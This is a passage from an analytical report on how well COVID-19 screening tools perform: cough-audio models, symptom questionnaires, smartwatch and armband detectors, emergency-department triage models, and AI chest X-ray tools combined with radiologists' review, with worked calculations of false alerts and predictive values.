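Even the AUC of 0.619 may overstate how well the audio reveals COVID-19. Matching can balance the groups only on what the researchers recorded, which excludes background noise and unreported symptoms. In an exploratory test with a simpler model, the researchers replaced each infected person's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected person. This should have removed anything specific to COVID-19, yet the AUC fell only from 0.60 to 0.55, rather than to 0.50, which is chance level. Other differences between the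 groups therefore probably account for some of the original score, though Coppock and colleagues do not consider the result conclusive.

### What a recording adds to a list of symptoms

Matching on symptoms is reasonable because a recording's practical value depends on how much it adds to what the tool's intended users can report in a questionnaire. COVID-19 does cause coughing, so a tool that recognises a cough has detected something relevant, but people already know whether they have a cough.

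Coppock and colleagues simulated a general population by sampling volunteers so that 65% of infected people and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. They then compared three models.

| Information used | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 0.733 | 0.717–0.748 |
| Symptoms and personal details | 0.757 | 0.743–0.771 |
| Both | 0.787 | 0.772–0.801 |

Adding the recording to the questionnaire raises the AUC by 0.03, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance. The recordings therefore contained some information that the questionnaire lacked, which is a reason to study them further.

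A recording can reveal ordinary symptoms that the questionnaire left out, so the gain does not show that the virus has its own effect on the voice. The questionnaire model had no information about fever or loss of smell and taste, which other studies had found to be among the most useful symptoms. Han and colleagues' questionnaire did cover them, and on that data a symptom model had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for the audio model. Asking a few more questions might provide some of the same gain without a recording.

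The gain is too small to justify adding a recording to every screening programme. When the researchers calculated expected utility, the combined model was better than the questionnaire under some assumptions about prevalence and the cost of isolation, and worse under others.

### What symptom questionnaires miss

Symptom questionnaires have serious weaknesses of their own. Menni, Valdes and colleagues (2020) built a prediction model from an app on which 2.6 million people in the UK and the US reported how they felt. The model adds up points for each answer and converts the total, x, into a probability:

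x = −1.32 − (0.01 × age) + 0.44 if male + 1.75 if smell and taste are lost + 0.31 if there is a severe or persistent cough + 0.49 if there is severe fatigue + 0.39 if the person is skipping meals

probability = eˣ ÷ (1 + eˣ)

For a 40-year-old woman who has lost her sense of smell and taste and is severely tired, x is −1.32 − 0.40 + 1.75 + 0.49 = 0.52. The probability is 63%, above the model's threshold of 50%. If she instead has a persistent cough, is severely tired and is skipping meals, but can still smell and taste, x is −0.53 and the probability is 37%. No woman can reach 50% in this model unless she reports losing her smell and taste. When Menni and colleagues left that symptom out of the model, sensitivity fell from 65% to 33%.

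Menni and colleagues' full model had an AUC of 0.76 and a specificity of 78% among UK users who had taken a viral test. Other respiratory viruses can also affect the sense of smell, and 23% of the UK users who tested negative reported losing smell and taste. The tested users were also atypical, because tests in the spring of 2020 went mainly to people with severe symptoms, health workers and contacts of known cases. When the researchers applied their model to 805,753 untested users with symptoms, it classified 140,312 as infected, which they warn may be too many.

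Elliott, Whitaker and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive symptoms for COVID-19 in the community*, largely avoided this problem by using REACT, which invited people at random and asked about symptoms before they knew their test results. Between June and December 2020, 4,168 of 979,709 participants tested positive. Only 37% of those who tested positive reported any of 26 symptoms in the previous week. Some of the others may have been about to fall ill or have already recovered, but a questionnaire about that week could not have identified them.

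False detections were just as great a problem. In the same months, 108,837 participants had at least one symptom, and 98.6% of them tested negative. Fewer than one participant in 200 was infected, so most symptoms had another cause.

Elliott and colleagues then chose the seven most useful symptoms: loss of smell, loss of taste, fever, a new persistent cough, chills, loss of appetite and muscle aches. Among people who reported some symptom in January 2021, a rule that flagged anyone with at least one of the seven had a sensitivity of 74%, a specificity of 64% and a positive predictive value of 9.7%. Only 45% of the infected participants that month reported any symptom, so the rule would have found about a third of all infections.

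The symptoms most useful for detecting COVID-19 also changed with the virus. The Alpha variant was more often associated with a sore throat and persistent cough than the original strain, and less often with loss of smell. A model that depends heavily on smell and taste, like Menni and colleagues' model, could therefore miss more cases as the virus changes.

Researchers have reported much higher accuracy for some symptom models, but the way staff collected the data can explain part of it. Zoabi, Deri-Rozov and Shomron (2021), in *Machine learning-based prediction of COVID-19 diagnosis based on symptoms*, predicted viral test results in Israel from eight yes-or-no facts, with an AUC of 0.90. But symptom records were more complete for people who had tested positive, and 96% of the people with a recorded headache were infected. A recorded headache was therefore partly a sign that someone had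 followed up a positive test. When the researchers left out headache, sore throat and shortness of breath, the three most affected symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.86. A clinic that used the full model and asked every patient about headaches would probably flag many uninfected people.

### How cough models perform on new data

A commercial cough test became less accurate when its developer tried it on new patients. ResApp Health's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) describes a pilot trial of the Australian company's smartphone test with 741 patients. In cross-validation, the test had a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 80%. The company then recruited 1,566 more patients in India and the United States, and sensitivity fell to 84% and specificity to 58%. The test now missed 16% of infected people instead of 8%, and wrongly flagged 42% of uninfected people instead of 20%.

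ResApp called this performance "not commercially viable". It suspected new variants, changes in the other illnesses that patients had, and confounders in its training data, but had not established the cause. Pfizer was buying ResApp at the time and had made part of the price depend on the result. Allen reports in *ResApp Health’s takeover bid from Pfizer shaved by $53m* that Pfizer had required a sensitivity of at least 86% and a specificity of at least 71%.

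Newer audio models have not solved the problem. *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Audio Models for COVID-19 Detection* (2025) trained four models on Coughvid, a public collection of coughs, and tested them on another collection, Coswara. The AUCs were between 0.43 and 0.50, no better than guessing. One model missed all 136 recordings from infected people.

*Why ML-based cough models do not generalize* (Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues, August 2026) investigated the causes of such failures in more detail, though for tuberculosis rather than COVID-19. The researchers trained models on each of three cough collections and tested them on the others. The best AUC within a collection was 0.76, but AUCs on other collections were often below 0.6. One collection, CODA, contains recordings from several countries, and the phones used differed by country. A model trained on CODA gave higher scores to people from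 countries where a larger share of participants had tuberculosis, whether or not they had it themselves. Among people without the disease, that share accounted for 95% of the differences between countries in average score.

The effect of the phone was clearest in Zambia, where researchers often recorded the same cough on several devices at once. Models usually did worse on a device they had not been trained on. A model trained on three phones together had an AUC of 0.73 on a separate audio recorder, compared with 0.66 to 0.73 for models trained on one phone. Zhang and colleagues also built a simple model from facts such as age, HIV status, weight loss and how long the cough had lasted. Trained on the Zambian data, it had an AUC of 0.75 there and about 0.65 on the other two collections, so it also lost accuracy but stayed above chance.

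These figures do not apply to COVID-19, since tuberculosis may affect a cough differently. The phone probably affects COVID-19 results too, because every cough recording depends on the microphone. Developers of a COVID-19 cough test would therefore need to record infected and uninfected people with similar symptoms on the same range of phones.

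## Why smartwatches and other body sensors raise false alarms

A smartwatch compares its wearer's readings with their own readings from earlier nights, which removes many of the differences between people that mislead cough tools. But heart rate and breathing change for many reasons besides infection. The watch also repeats its test every day, so even a low daily rate of false detections adds up. In a study of New York health workers, about nine in ten alerts were not linked to a confirmed infection.

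### From heartbeats to an alert

*Assessment of physiological signs associated with COVID-19 measured using wearable devices* (Natarajan, Su and Heneghan, 2020) describes a detector developed at the watchmaker Fitbit. It uses breathing rate, heart rate and two measures of heart-rate variability (how much the time between beats changes) from each night's sleep. Illness tends to raise breathing rate and heart rate and lower the variability. Fever is one reason, since a 1 °C rise in body temperature adds about 8.5 heartbeats per minute on average.

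A sleeping heart rate of 63 may be high for one person and normal for another, so the software converts each measurement into a Z-score:

Z = (tonight's value − the person's recent average) ÷ the person's recent standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the value usually varies from night to night. Suppose two people average 58 beats per minute and both reach 63 tonight. If the first person's standard deviation is 2 and the second's is 5, their Z values are 2.5 and 1, so only the first person's reading is unusual.

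A small convolutional network takes in the Z-scores for the last five nights, arranged in a grid of 20 numbers, along with the person's age, sex and body mass index. If one or two nights are missing, the software estimates their Z-scores from the other nights. The network scores how likely the person is to be ill that day, and a score above the threshold triggers an alert. None of these inputs is specific to the coronavirus, and the detector also flagged many people with influenza.

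COVID-19 can disturb the personal baseline. Radin, Quer and colleagues (2021) found in *Assessment of Prolonged Physiological and Behavioral Changes Associated With COVID-19 Infection* that resting heart rate took an average of 79 days to return to normal after symptoms began. A baseline that includes those weeks could make a new illness harder to notice.

Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested their network on 1,257 people who had reported a positive viral test and symptoms. They labelled days 21 to 8 before symptoms began as healthy and days 1 to 7 after the day of onset as ill, and left out the days in between. At 95% specificity, sensitivity was 43.7%. Both figures count days instead of people, so the network flagged about 44 of every 100 ill days and 5 of every 100 healthy ones.

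Detection before symptoms, the main attraction of a watch, was weaker. On the day before symptoms began, the detector flagged 15% of people. It also flagged about 5% on days when they were presumably healthy, so roughly a third of those early detections would probably have happened even without an infection.

### The Northwell study

In *Detection of Common Respiratory Infections, Including COVID-19, Using Consumer Wearable Devices*, Esmaeilpour, Natarajan and colleagues (2024) tested the same detector on staff and affiliates of Northwell Health, a New York hospital group. The researchers sent alerts as they arose and asked people to get tested, whereas the earlier study relied on people's memories of past illness.

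The researchers enrolled 577 people between January and July 2022 and gave each a Fitbit watch. Eighteen dropped out, and 89 wore the watch too rarely for the detector to make predictions, which left 470. The detector learned each person's baseline over 18 days. After that, anyone who received an alert was supposed to take a laboratory test for SARS-CoV-2 and other respiratory infections, and staff followed up with those who did not get in touch. The test was free, and participants received $25 for travel.

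The detector produced 665 alerts. People took a test after 512 of them and ignored the other 153. The tests confirmed 63 infections, of which 29 were COVID-19 and 34 were others, such as colds and influenza. The table shows how the results depend on what counts as a correct detection.

| Infection counted | Positive tests | Preceded by an alert within 8 days | Detection rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
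| COVID-19, laboratory test | 31 | 28 | 90% | 4% |
| COVID-19, laboratory or home test | 45 | 29 | 64% | 4% |
| Any respiratory infection, laboratory test | 66 | 62 | 94% | 9% |
| Any respiratory infection, laboratory or home test | 80 | 63 | 79% | 9% |

Esmaeilpour and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 4% to 10%. They counted the 153 ignored alerts as false, which may make this range slightly too low. But even among the 512 alerts that led to a test, only 12% came with a confirmed infection of any kind. The laboratory ran about 18 tests for each case of COVID-19 it confirmed after an alert.

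The researchers put the infection rate at 198 cases per 100,000 people per week. That matches the 31 laboratory-confirmed cases spread over the study's 28 calendar weeks, but each person was due to take part for only 16. Infection was therefore probably more common among participants than the figure suggests, and the PPV could be even lower in a population with fewer infections.

The 90% detection rate is not comparable with the earlier sensitivity of 43.7%. The earlier figure is calculated per day, whereas the new one treats an infection as detected if there was at least one alert in the eight days before the positive test. More importantly, people mostly took the laboratory test because they had received an alert, so nearly all the infections it found necessarily followed one. An infection without an alert was identified only if the person tested for another reason and reported the result.

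Only one of the 14 COVID-19 cases found by home tests followed an alert, which suggests a much lower sensitivity. This figure understates sensitivity, because people with an alert were sent to the laboratory instead, and the dates of the home tests were uncertain. To measure sensitivity properly, the researchers would have had to test everyone at regular intervals, including people with no alert and no symptoms.

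### What accompanied the false alerts

The day after an alert, participants answered questions about their sleep, stress, exercise, drinking and health. Esmaeilpour and colleagues received 569 completed surveys and assigned each alert to one category.

| Reported event | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed respiratory infection | 63 | 11.1% |
| Other illness or medical event | 28 | 4.9% |
| Stress | 91 | 16.0% |
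| Poor sleep | 78 | 13.7% |
| Unusually intense exercise | 55 | 9.7% |
| More than two alcoholic drinks | 25 | 4.4% |
| Strong pain | 13 | 2.3% |
| More than two caffeinated drinks after noon | 9 | 1.6% |
| No reason found | 207 | 36.4% |

"Other illness" included stomach bugs, allergies, recovery from surgery and COVID-19 booster shots. Many of these strain the body in ways the detector cannot distinguish from an infection. But the survey doesn't prove that the reported events caused the alerts. Participants filled it in only after an alert, and hospital workers in 2022 may have reported stress and poor sleep on many other days too. An alert may also have prompted them to look for an explanation.

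Even so, the answers suggest that waiting a day could prevent some unnecessary tests. In 48% of the surveys, the participant reported stress, poor sleep, exercise, alcohol, caffeine or pain, and might reasonably have delayed testing. The risk is that someone who slept badly because of an early infection would also wait.

Checking for symptoms could also reduce false alarms. Of the 31 people with laboratory-confirmed COVID-19, 25 reported a cough, sore throat or runny nose at some point from ten days before the test to ten days after it. Fewer than one in ten of those who tested negative reported a symptom in the same period. A rule that required both an alert and a symptom would have spared most uninfected people a laboratory test. But some of those symptoms may have started after the alert, and waiting for them would lose the early warning a watch is meant to give.

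### How false alerts add up

In the Northwell study, the estimated rate of false detections was 2% per daily prediction, which sounds low. If p is the daily rate and n the number of days, an uninfected person can expect n × p false alerts. If each day is independent of the others, the chance of getting at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Days of use | Expected false alerts at 2% a day | Chance of at least one |
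|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.1 | 13% |
| 30 | 0.6 | 45% |
| 94 | 1.9 | 85% |
| 365 | 7.3 | 99.9% |

The study was meant to last 16 weeks, or 112 days, for each person. After the 18-day baseline, 94 days remained, so each person would be expected to have nearly two false alerts. The actual average was 1.4 alerts per person, of which 1.3 were false.

One reason is that the researchers suppressed alerts for five days after each one, to spare people repeated tests, but the 665 pauses add up to only about seven days per person. The main reason seems to be that the detector made predictions on far fewer days than were available. It needed data from at least three of the last five nights, and it made 27,636 predictions in total, or about 59 per person. At a false-alert rate of 2% a day, 59 days would give 1.2 false alerts, close to the number observed. Individual totals varied widely, and at least one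 person had 102 predictions, so 94 predictions was not a strict limit.

Suppressing repeat alerts may also explain why the daily rate was 2% when Natarajan and colleagues had found 4% in 300 healthy Fitbit users. The earlier study counted every day in a run of false detections, whereas the Northwell system would have sent only one alert per run. In the earlier study, only 61% of runs lasted a single day, compared with 92% in a simulation where false detections fell at random. One cause may be the five-night grid, which lets a single bad night affect several predictions. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence that the detector had become more specific.

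False alerts were also unevenly spread. Of the 470 participants, 172 never had one, while one person had eight, for reasons the researchers could not identify. Among the 300 healthy users in the earlier study, half had false detections on fewer than 2.8% of days, but a tenth had them on more than 9.4%, or at least nine days in three months of use. Even if a hospital finds the average rate acceptable, a few people can have so many false alerts that they would soon learn to ignore their watch.

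A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more infections. Natarajan and colleagues found that raising specificity from 95% to 99% cut sensitivity from 43.7% to 25.9%. At the stricter threshold, the detector flagged only 7% of people on the day before their symptoms began.

### The Stanford study

*Real-time alerting system for COVID-19 and other stress events using wearable data* (Alavi, Bogu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler method that works on several brands of watch. Its NightSignal algorithm averages a person's resting heart rate between midnight and 7 a.m. and compares it with the median of all nights so far. If the rate is about four beats per minute above that median on successive nights, the app shows a red alert. The algorithm uses fixed rules and no neural network, so it could run on a phone.

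The Stanford researchers enrolled 3,318 people between November 2020 and July 2021, and 2,117 of them received daily results. The ethics approval did not allow the team to advise anyone to isolate or get tested. Participants reported their own tests, symptoms and activities.

Alavi and colleagues report that 67 of 84 infected people (80%) had a red alert by the time symptoms began, or by the date of diagnosis if they had no symptoms. For those with symptoms, the first sign came a median of three days before onset. However, 50 of the 84 had tested positive before they joined, so the researchers ran the algorithm on those participants' old data. They report similar results for the 34 who tested positive later.

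An infection counted as detected if the person had at least one red alert in the preceding 21 days, a generous window. Uninfected people also had red alerts, averaging 1.30 alert days in 21 if they had tested negative and 1.09 if they had never been tested. If alert days fell at random, about two-thirds of untested people would have at least one in any 21-day period. Alerts tend to come in runs, so the real share is lower, but some of the 67 detections were probably coincidences.

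Good evidence still links the alerts to infection. Infected people had 3.42 alert days in the same length of time, about three times as many as the others. Their runs of alerts also lasted longer, averaging 6.2 days, compared with 3.5 for people who had tested negative. A system that waited for a longer run would probably raise fewer false alarms, but it would also lose some of the three days' warning.

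The daily false alarm rate was much higher than at Northwell. The algorithm gave red alerts on 12,186 of the 99,310 days that should have been green, a specificity of 87.7%. At that rate, a person would have about 2.6 false alert days in three weeks, twice the averages just given. Nights without data, or differences in how long people took part, might explain that difference. The five-day pauses helped lower Northwell's rate to 2%, so the real difference between the two systems may be smaller.

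The reported triggers were much the same as at Northwell. Among people who had tested negative, red alerts were most often linked to stress, intense exercise and alcohol, and in individual cases to high altitude and a bacterial lung infection. Red alerts were 1.4 times as common over the winter holidays. Vaccination often set off alerts within a day or two, so a mass vaccination campaign could register as an outbreak in a system that monitored many watches.

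Alavi and colleagues report that 73% of the surveyed participants who received alerts found how often the alerts came acceptable. These participants didn't have to do anything in response, so the finding may not apply to a workplace where each alert means a test or a day at home.

### An armband for screening at the door

In March 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the emergency use of the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, an armband that takes a single reading. The FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* explains that light sensors record the pulse of blood in the upper arm for three to five minutes. A machine-learning model then looks for signs of conditions such as hypercoagulation, in which blood clots more easily than normal. The armband shows a red light if it finds the signs, green if it does not and blue if the reading is inconclusive. Hypercoagulation is common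 in COVID-19 patients, but sepsis, cancer and severe allergic reactions can also trigger a positive result.

The FDA's *Fact Sheet for Users* (2021) reports two studies of people without symptoms. In a hospital, the armband flagged 68 of 69 infected people and 22 of 398 uninfected ones. In a school, it flagged all seven infected people and none of the 412 uninfected ones.

The difference in false detections between the hospital and the school is too large to be chance, although the FDA described the two sets of results as similar. At the hospital's rate, the school would have had about 23 false detections. Other conditions that turn the light red may have been more common among people in the hospital. The school also had only seven infected people, too few to establish sensitivity, which could plausibly have been as low as 65% there.

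If the armband's error rates at the hospital held among 10,000 people, 2% of them infected, it would detect 197 of the 200 infected people and wrongly flag about 540 others, a PPV of 27%. If a school screened everyone each morning, false alarms would also accumulate, as they do with a watch. At the hospital's rate, an uninfected pupil could expect about one red light in four weeks.

To account for this uncertainty, the FDA allowed only trained staff to use the armband, and only on people over five who had no symptoms and had just had a normal temperature reading. Staff were to treat a red light like a fever, as a reason for further steps such as a viral test. According to the fact sheet, they must not use the device to diagnose or exclude infection. In its authorisation letter, the FDA (2021) also required a follow-up study of 100 consecutive people with a red light and 1,000 with a green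 light, all of whom would have a viral test the same day. Testing the green-light group would reveal missed cases, which the Northwell design could not count.

The FDA has since announced that the emergency declaration for COVID-19 medical devices will end on 26 December 2026. Authorisations that depend on the declaration, including the armband's, will end with it.

### Ruling out infection in the emergency department

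False alarms do less harm when a better test will soon correct them. *Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care* describes the CURIAL models, which Soltan, Yang and colleagues (2022) developed at Oxford to identify patients who probably do not have COVID-19. CURIAL-Rapide combines vital signs such as breathing rate with a full blood count, which a bedside machine can produce in about ten minutes. CURIAL-Lab adds other routine blood tests. Patients with a positive CURIAL result wait in an area with extra precautions until RT-PCR confirms or rules out infection.

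The models kept much of their accuracy at three other English hospital groups, where CURIAL-Rapide had AUCs of 0.84 to 0.85. Its error rates varied more. A threshold meant to give 90% sensitivity gave 83.5% in Portsmouth, with a specificity of 63.6%, and 74.3% in Bedfordshire, with a specificity of 81.8%.

The researchers then ran CURIAL-Rapide in an Oxford emergency department from February to May 2021, without showing the results to the doctors. Results came a median of 45 minutes after a patient arrived, compared with more than seven and a half hours for RT-PCR. Ten of the 436 patients who had a viral test were positive, but the published percentages imply that the accuracy figures cover only eight infected and 356 uninfected patients.

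| | Infected patients flagged | Uninfected patients flagged | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURIAL-Rapide | 7 of 8 | 52 of 356 | 11.9% | 99.7% |
| First doctor's judgement | 6 of 8 | 53 of 356 | 10.2% | 99.3% |

The tool's PPV is almost as low as that of the Northwell watches, but it could still be useful because it is meant to rule out infection. Its NPV is high partly because only about 2% of these patients were infected. With only eight infected patients, the true sensitivity could be from 53% to 98%. The one missed case may not have been a current infection, because the patient had tested positive ten days earlier and had no symptoms.

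Soltan and colleagues emphasise that CURIAL-Rapide correctly cleared 31 of the 53 uninfected patients whom doctors had sent to the area for suspected cases. But the counts also imply that it flagged about 30 uninfected patients whom the doctors had cleared. Using the tool instead of the doctors' judgement would have put nearly as many uninfected patients in that area, though many would have been different people.

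The case for the tool is stronger when it is combined with rapid antigen tests. Among 3,207 patients admitted in Oxford during the second wave, 11% of whom were infected, antigen tests alone found 57% of the infections. Treating patients as suspected cases if either the antigen test or CURIAL-Rapide was positive raised the share found to 88%. By the published rates, the combination would have caught about 110 more infected patients and flagged about 570 uninfected ones. For each additional case found, the hospital would have kept roughly five uninfected patients under extra precautions, usually for the 12 to 24 hours that RT-PCR took.

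## What a human check adds to an AI result

A reviewer can correct an AI result only by looking at the case and having some reason to judge it differently. In some ways of combining AI with a radiologist, the radiologist never sees most of the images. A radiologist who looks at the same X-ray as the tool may be misled by the same shadow, or may also miss an infection because the lungs look clear.

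### Which errors a person gets to see

*The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes three ways to combine AI with a radiologist's reading. In the first, the software analyses every image and the radiologist examines what it has marked. In the second, the radiologist reads the image unaided and then looks again with the AI result, which is how many approved products work. In the third, called concurrent reading, the radiologist sees the AI result from the start. A hospital can also use AI only to sort the queue, so that radiologists still read every image but begin with the suspicious ones.

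| Arrangement | Images a person reads | False detections | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reads first | Only the flagged ones | The reviewer can overrule them | Nobody looks at them |
| AI reads second | All | The reader can reject them | The reader can find them before seeing the AI result |
| Both read at once | All | The reader can reject them | The reader can find them, though a negative result on the screen may discourage a closer look |
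| AI orders the queue | All | An uninfected patient moves ahead of others | An infected patient waits longer for a reading |

Reading only the images the AI flags saves the most work but cannot reveal missed cases. When the Monza X-ray tool screens 10,000 people at 2% prevalence, it flags 2,129 and clears 7,871, including 11 who are infected. In the study by Ippolito and colleagues, the more experienced of two radiologists had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 79.8%. If a radiologist with those rates also read the cleared images, they would find nearly all of the 11 but wrongly flag about 1,590 uninfected people. Where infection is rare, viral tests on a sample of the cleared patients are a better way to look for missed cases.

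### Evidence from outside the image

A doctor who talks to the patient can judge how likely infection was before the scan. If the patient has no known contact with a case and the doctor estimates a 2% probability, a positive result from the Monza tool raises it to about 9%. If the patient's partner tested positive last week, the doctor might estimate 20%, and the same result raises it to about 54%. When a tool receives only the image, the doctor has to account for the other information. Some software uses it too. *Role of Imaging in the Management of Patients with SARS-CoV-2 Lung Involvement* mentions a model that combined CT with symptoms, exposure history and laboratory tests, and had an AUC of 0.92 and a sensitivity comparable to a senior chest radiologist's.

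Earlier images help because a hazy patch that was already there two years ago is more likely to be a scar than a new infection. The patient's age matters for a similar reason. Vasilev, Vladzymyrskyy and colleagues (2023), in *AI-Based CXR First Reading*, ran a commercial tool for general chest findings on 4,752 X-rays in Moscow. Experts confirmed 153 of its results as false positives. In 139 of these, the tool had marked findings such as fibrosis, calcification or an enlarged heart, which the radiologists had overlooked because they were small or left out as unimportant. Radiologists often sum up such changes in older patients as normal for their age, but the tool received only the image files.

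Radiologists can also compare the front view with a lateral (side) view. *Navigating the Spectrum* (Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues, 2024) examined another general chest tool, which used only the front view. The tool could miss small amounts of fluid around the lungs that show best from the side, and it misclassified dense breast tissue, congested blood vessels and poorly defined lung masses as pneumonia. Neither tool was built to detect COVID-19, but congested vessels are a sign of heart failure, which also brings breathless patients to emergency departments. A doctor can recognise and treat heart failure that a tool would leave undiagnosed if it outputs only "COVID-19" or "not COVID-19".

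The doctor can also order a viral test, whatever the AI result. This test may matter more than the doctor's own opinion about infection, because the emergency doctors in Oxford at first wrongly flagged about as many uninfected patients as CURIAL-Rapide did.

### Checking the flagged cases among 10,000 people

Suppose a radiologist with the Monza error rates reviews the 2,129 flagged X-rays, and their errors are independent of the tool's. The radiologist keeps 96% of the 189 true detections, or 182, and wrongly keeps 20.2% of the 1,940 false ones, or 392. The PPV rises from 9% to 32%, so about two in three of the remaining positives are still false.

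If the radiologist makes exactly the same errors as the tool, all 1,940 false detections remain. A viral test does much better, assuming a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, as the table does.

| Check on the 2,129 flagged people | True detections left | False detections left | PPV | Infected people missed, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 189 | 1,940 | 9% | 11 |
| Radiologist, same errors as the AI | 189 | 1,940 | 9% | 11 |
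| Radiologist, independent errors | 182 | 392 | 32% | 18 |
| Viral test | 170 | 10 | 95% | 30 |
| Radiologist (independent errors), then viral test | 164 | 2 | 99% | 36 |

Every check that removes false detections also discards some real ones. The tool misses 11 infected people, the radiologist wrongly clears another seven, and the viral test then misses 18 of the remaining 182. A hospital that treats the final negative as proof that a patient is not infected would send 36 infected people home or to a shared ward.

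Having a radiologist review the X-rays before anyone is swabbed reduces the number of viral tests from 2,129 to 574. At the CDC's price of $75 to $100 per test, this saves roughly $55 to $73 per X-ray reviewed. That could well pay for the review, and in early 2020, when swabs were scarce, it would have freed them for other patients. But it also leads to six more missed cases and a longer wait for people who still need a swab.

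### How often radiologists repeat the AI's errors

The PPV of 32% holds only if the radiologist and the tool make independent errors, and the Monza data suggest that their errors overlapped. Ippolito and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 between the two. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Independent errors at these rates would have given a kappa of about 0.60.

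The radiologist repeated an estimated six in ten, or slightly fewer, of the tool's errors. When two readers sort images into two groups, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong. If the kappa of 0.82 applies to the 2,140 X-rays of infected and healthy people, the radiologist and the tool disagreed on about 150. The tool made 206 errors and the radiologist 187, so both must have been wrong on about 120 images. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 30. The estimate is rough because the paper's counts are inconsistent and it does not say clearly which images the kappa covers. If the radiologist accepted six in ten of the false detections in the screening example, about 1,160 would remain and the PPV would be about 14%.

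Errors overlapped much less in a study of other chest conditions. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) compared a commercial AI tool with one emergency physician on X-rays from 920 patients in Türkiye. The physician did not see the AI results, and a CT scan taken within four hours served as the reference standard. Across eight findings, such as collapsed lung and rib fracture, the AI's sensitivity was 73% and the physician's was 62%. Damar and Yaman then calculated how two rules for combining the readings would perform.

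| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.0% | 97.0% |
| Physician alone | 62.0% | 92.5% |
| Positive only if both report the finding | 45.0% | 99.5% |
| Positive if either reports it | 90.0% | 90.0% |

If their errors were independent, the AI and the person would both detect 0.73 × 0.62 = 45% of the findings, which matches the observed rate. Both reported a false finding in only 0.5% of the negative assessments, about twice the rate expected from independent errors. If a person checks only the AI's positives, a finding counts only when both detect it, so this approach would have missed more than half of the findings in this study.

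It is unclear how far these results apply to COVID-19. Many infected patients have clear lungs, which leaves little for a radiologist or an AI tool to find, so the two should miss the same patients more often than they do with rib fractures. A viral test is more likely to err on different patients because it detects the virus rather than its effects on the lungs.

### Radiologists' accuracy on COVID-19 X-rays

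The radiologist in the Monza study had to distinguish infected patients from people with healthy lungs. Other studies of COVID-19 used harder comparisons, and radiologists did much worse. In *COVID-19 Diagnosis on Chest Radiograph Using Artificial Intelligence*, Baruah, Runge and colleagues (2022) chose X-rays from 120 patients with symptoms, half of whom had tested positive. Three radiologists had a combined AUC of 0.67, and a commercial AI tool had 0.68. The radiologists' sensitivity was 60.9% and their specificity 60.0%, while the tool scored about 65% on both. Baruah and colleagues conclude that the tool was not inferior, but with only 120 images, both AUCs had confidence intervals nearly 0.2 wide, so the study could have missed a sizeable difference in either direction.

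Radiologists with these error rates would be poor reviewers. In the screening example, if their errors were independent of the AI's, they would keep 115 of the 189 true detections and 776 of the 1,940 false ones. The PPV would rise only from 9% to 13%, and missed cases would increase from 11 to 85.

In *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs*, seven radiologists had an average sensitivity of 38.3% and a specificity of 84.3%, compared with 68.3% and 96.6% for the model. The test set included 38 X-rays from infected patients that the original reports had called normal. The model flagged 17 of these as COVID-19, while no radiologist identified more than two. A reviewer who overruled those 17 results because the lungs looked clear would have turned correct detections into missed cases. But a reviewer who sees nothing in an image cannot tell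 whether the model has found a faint sign of disease or a feature unrelated to it. The test images came from the developers' own source, and the model's AUC fell from 0.93 there to 0.84 and 0.80 on two external sets, so its advantage might be smaller elsewhere.

Tests comparing AI with radiologists on newly arriving patients gave mixed results. *Development and prospective validation of COVID-19 chest X-ray screening model* reports that CovIx performed about as well as four radiologists on 3,289 emergency X-rays in Glasgow. Morton (2022), in *AI falls short diagnosing COVID-19 in real-world trial*, reports that the Minnesota model followed by Sun and colleagues did worse than radiologists across its 12 hospitals. A hospital therefore needs to measure the accuracy of both its reviewers and the tool on the same local patients.

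### How radiologists perform with AI results in front of them

Seeing the AI result may change a radiologist's reading, so their combined accuracy has to be measured in experiments. *Computer-aided diagnosis of chest X-ray for COVID-19* (Miyazaki, Ikejima and colleagues, 2023) reports the most informative one for COVID-19. Eight Japanese radiologists each read 180 X-rays twice, at least a month apart, once with the AI result and once without. The patients were split equally between COVID-19 pneumonia, bacterial pneumonia and normal lungs. The images came from a hospital that had supplied none of the AI's training data.

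| | Sensitivity for COVID-19 | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone (average) | 55% | 82% | 0.716 |
| Radiologists with AI (average) | 60% | 83% | 0.762 |
| AI alone | 67% | 78% | 0.786 |

The 83% is the average of the eight individual results. The paper prints 72.3%, apparently by mistake. With AI, the radiologists found a few more infected patients without raising more false alarms, and senior and junior readers gained about equally. Their AUC was still lower than that of the AI alone, but the interval for the AI, from 0.71 to 0.86, is too wide to say that their involvement made the results worse. The radiologists also had no information about symptoms or history and no earlier images, so the experiment left out much of what a doctor would normally contribute.

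Other COVID-19 studies had similar results. Baruah and colleagues cite one in which AI assistance raised physicians' sensitivity from 47% to 61%. Diagnostic Imaging reports that AI assistance helped radiologists tell COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia, improving sensitivity and specificity.

Studies of AI tools for general chest imaging, rather than COVID-19, show more clearly how people handle false detections. Kromrey and colleagues ran their tool on X-rays from 1,506 patients at a German hospital. Where it disagreed with the original report, two chest radiologists reviewed the X-ray again, knowing the AI result. AI alone produced 1.7 times as many positive findings as the radiologists using it. For pneumonia, the tool flagged 422 cases; the radiologists rejected 256 and added only 13 that it had missed. The study did not check these judgments against CT scans or laboratory tests, so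 some of the rejected findings may have been real.

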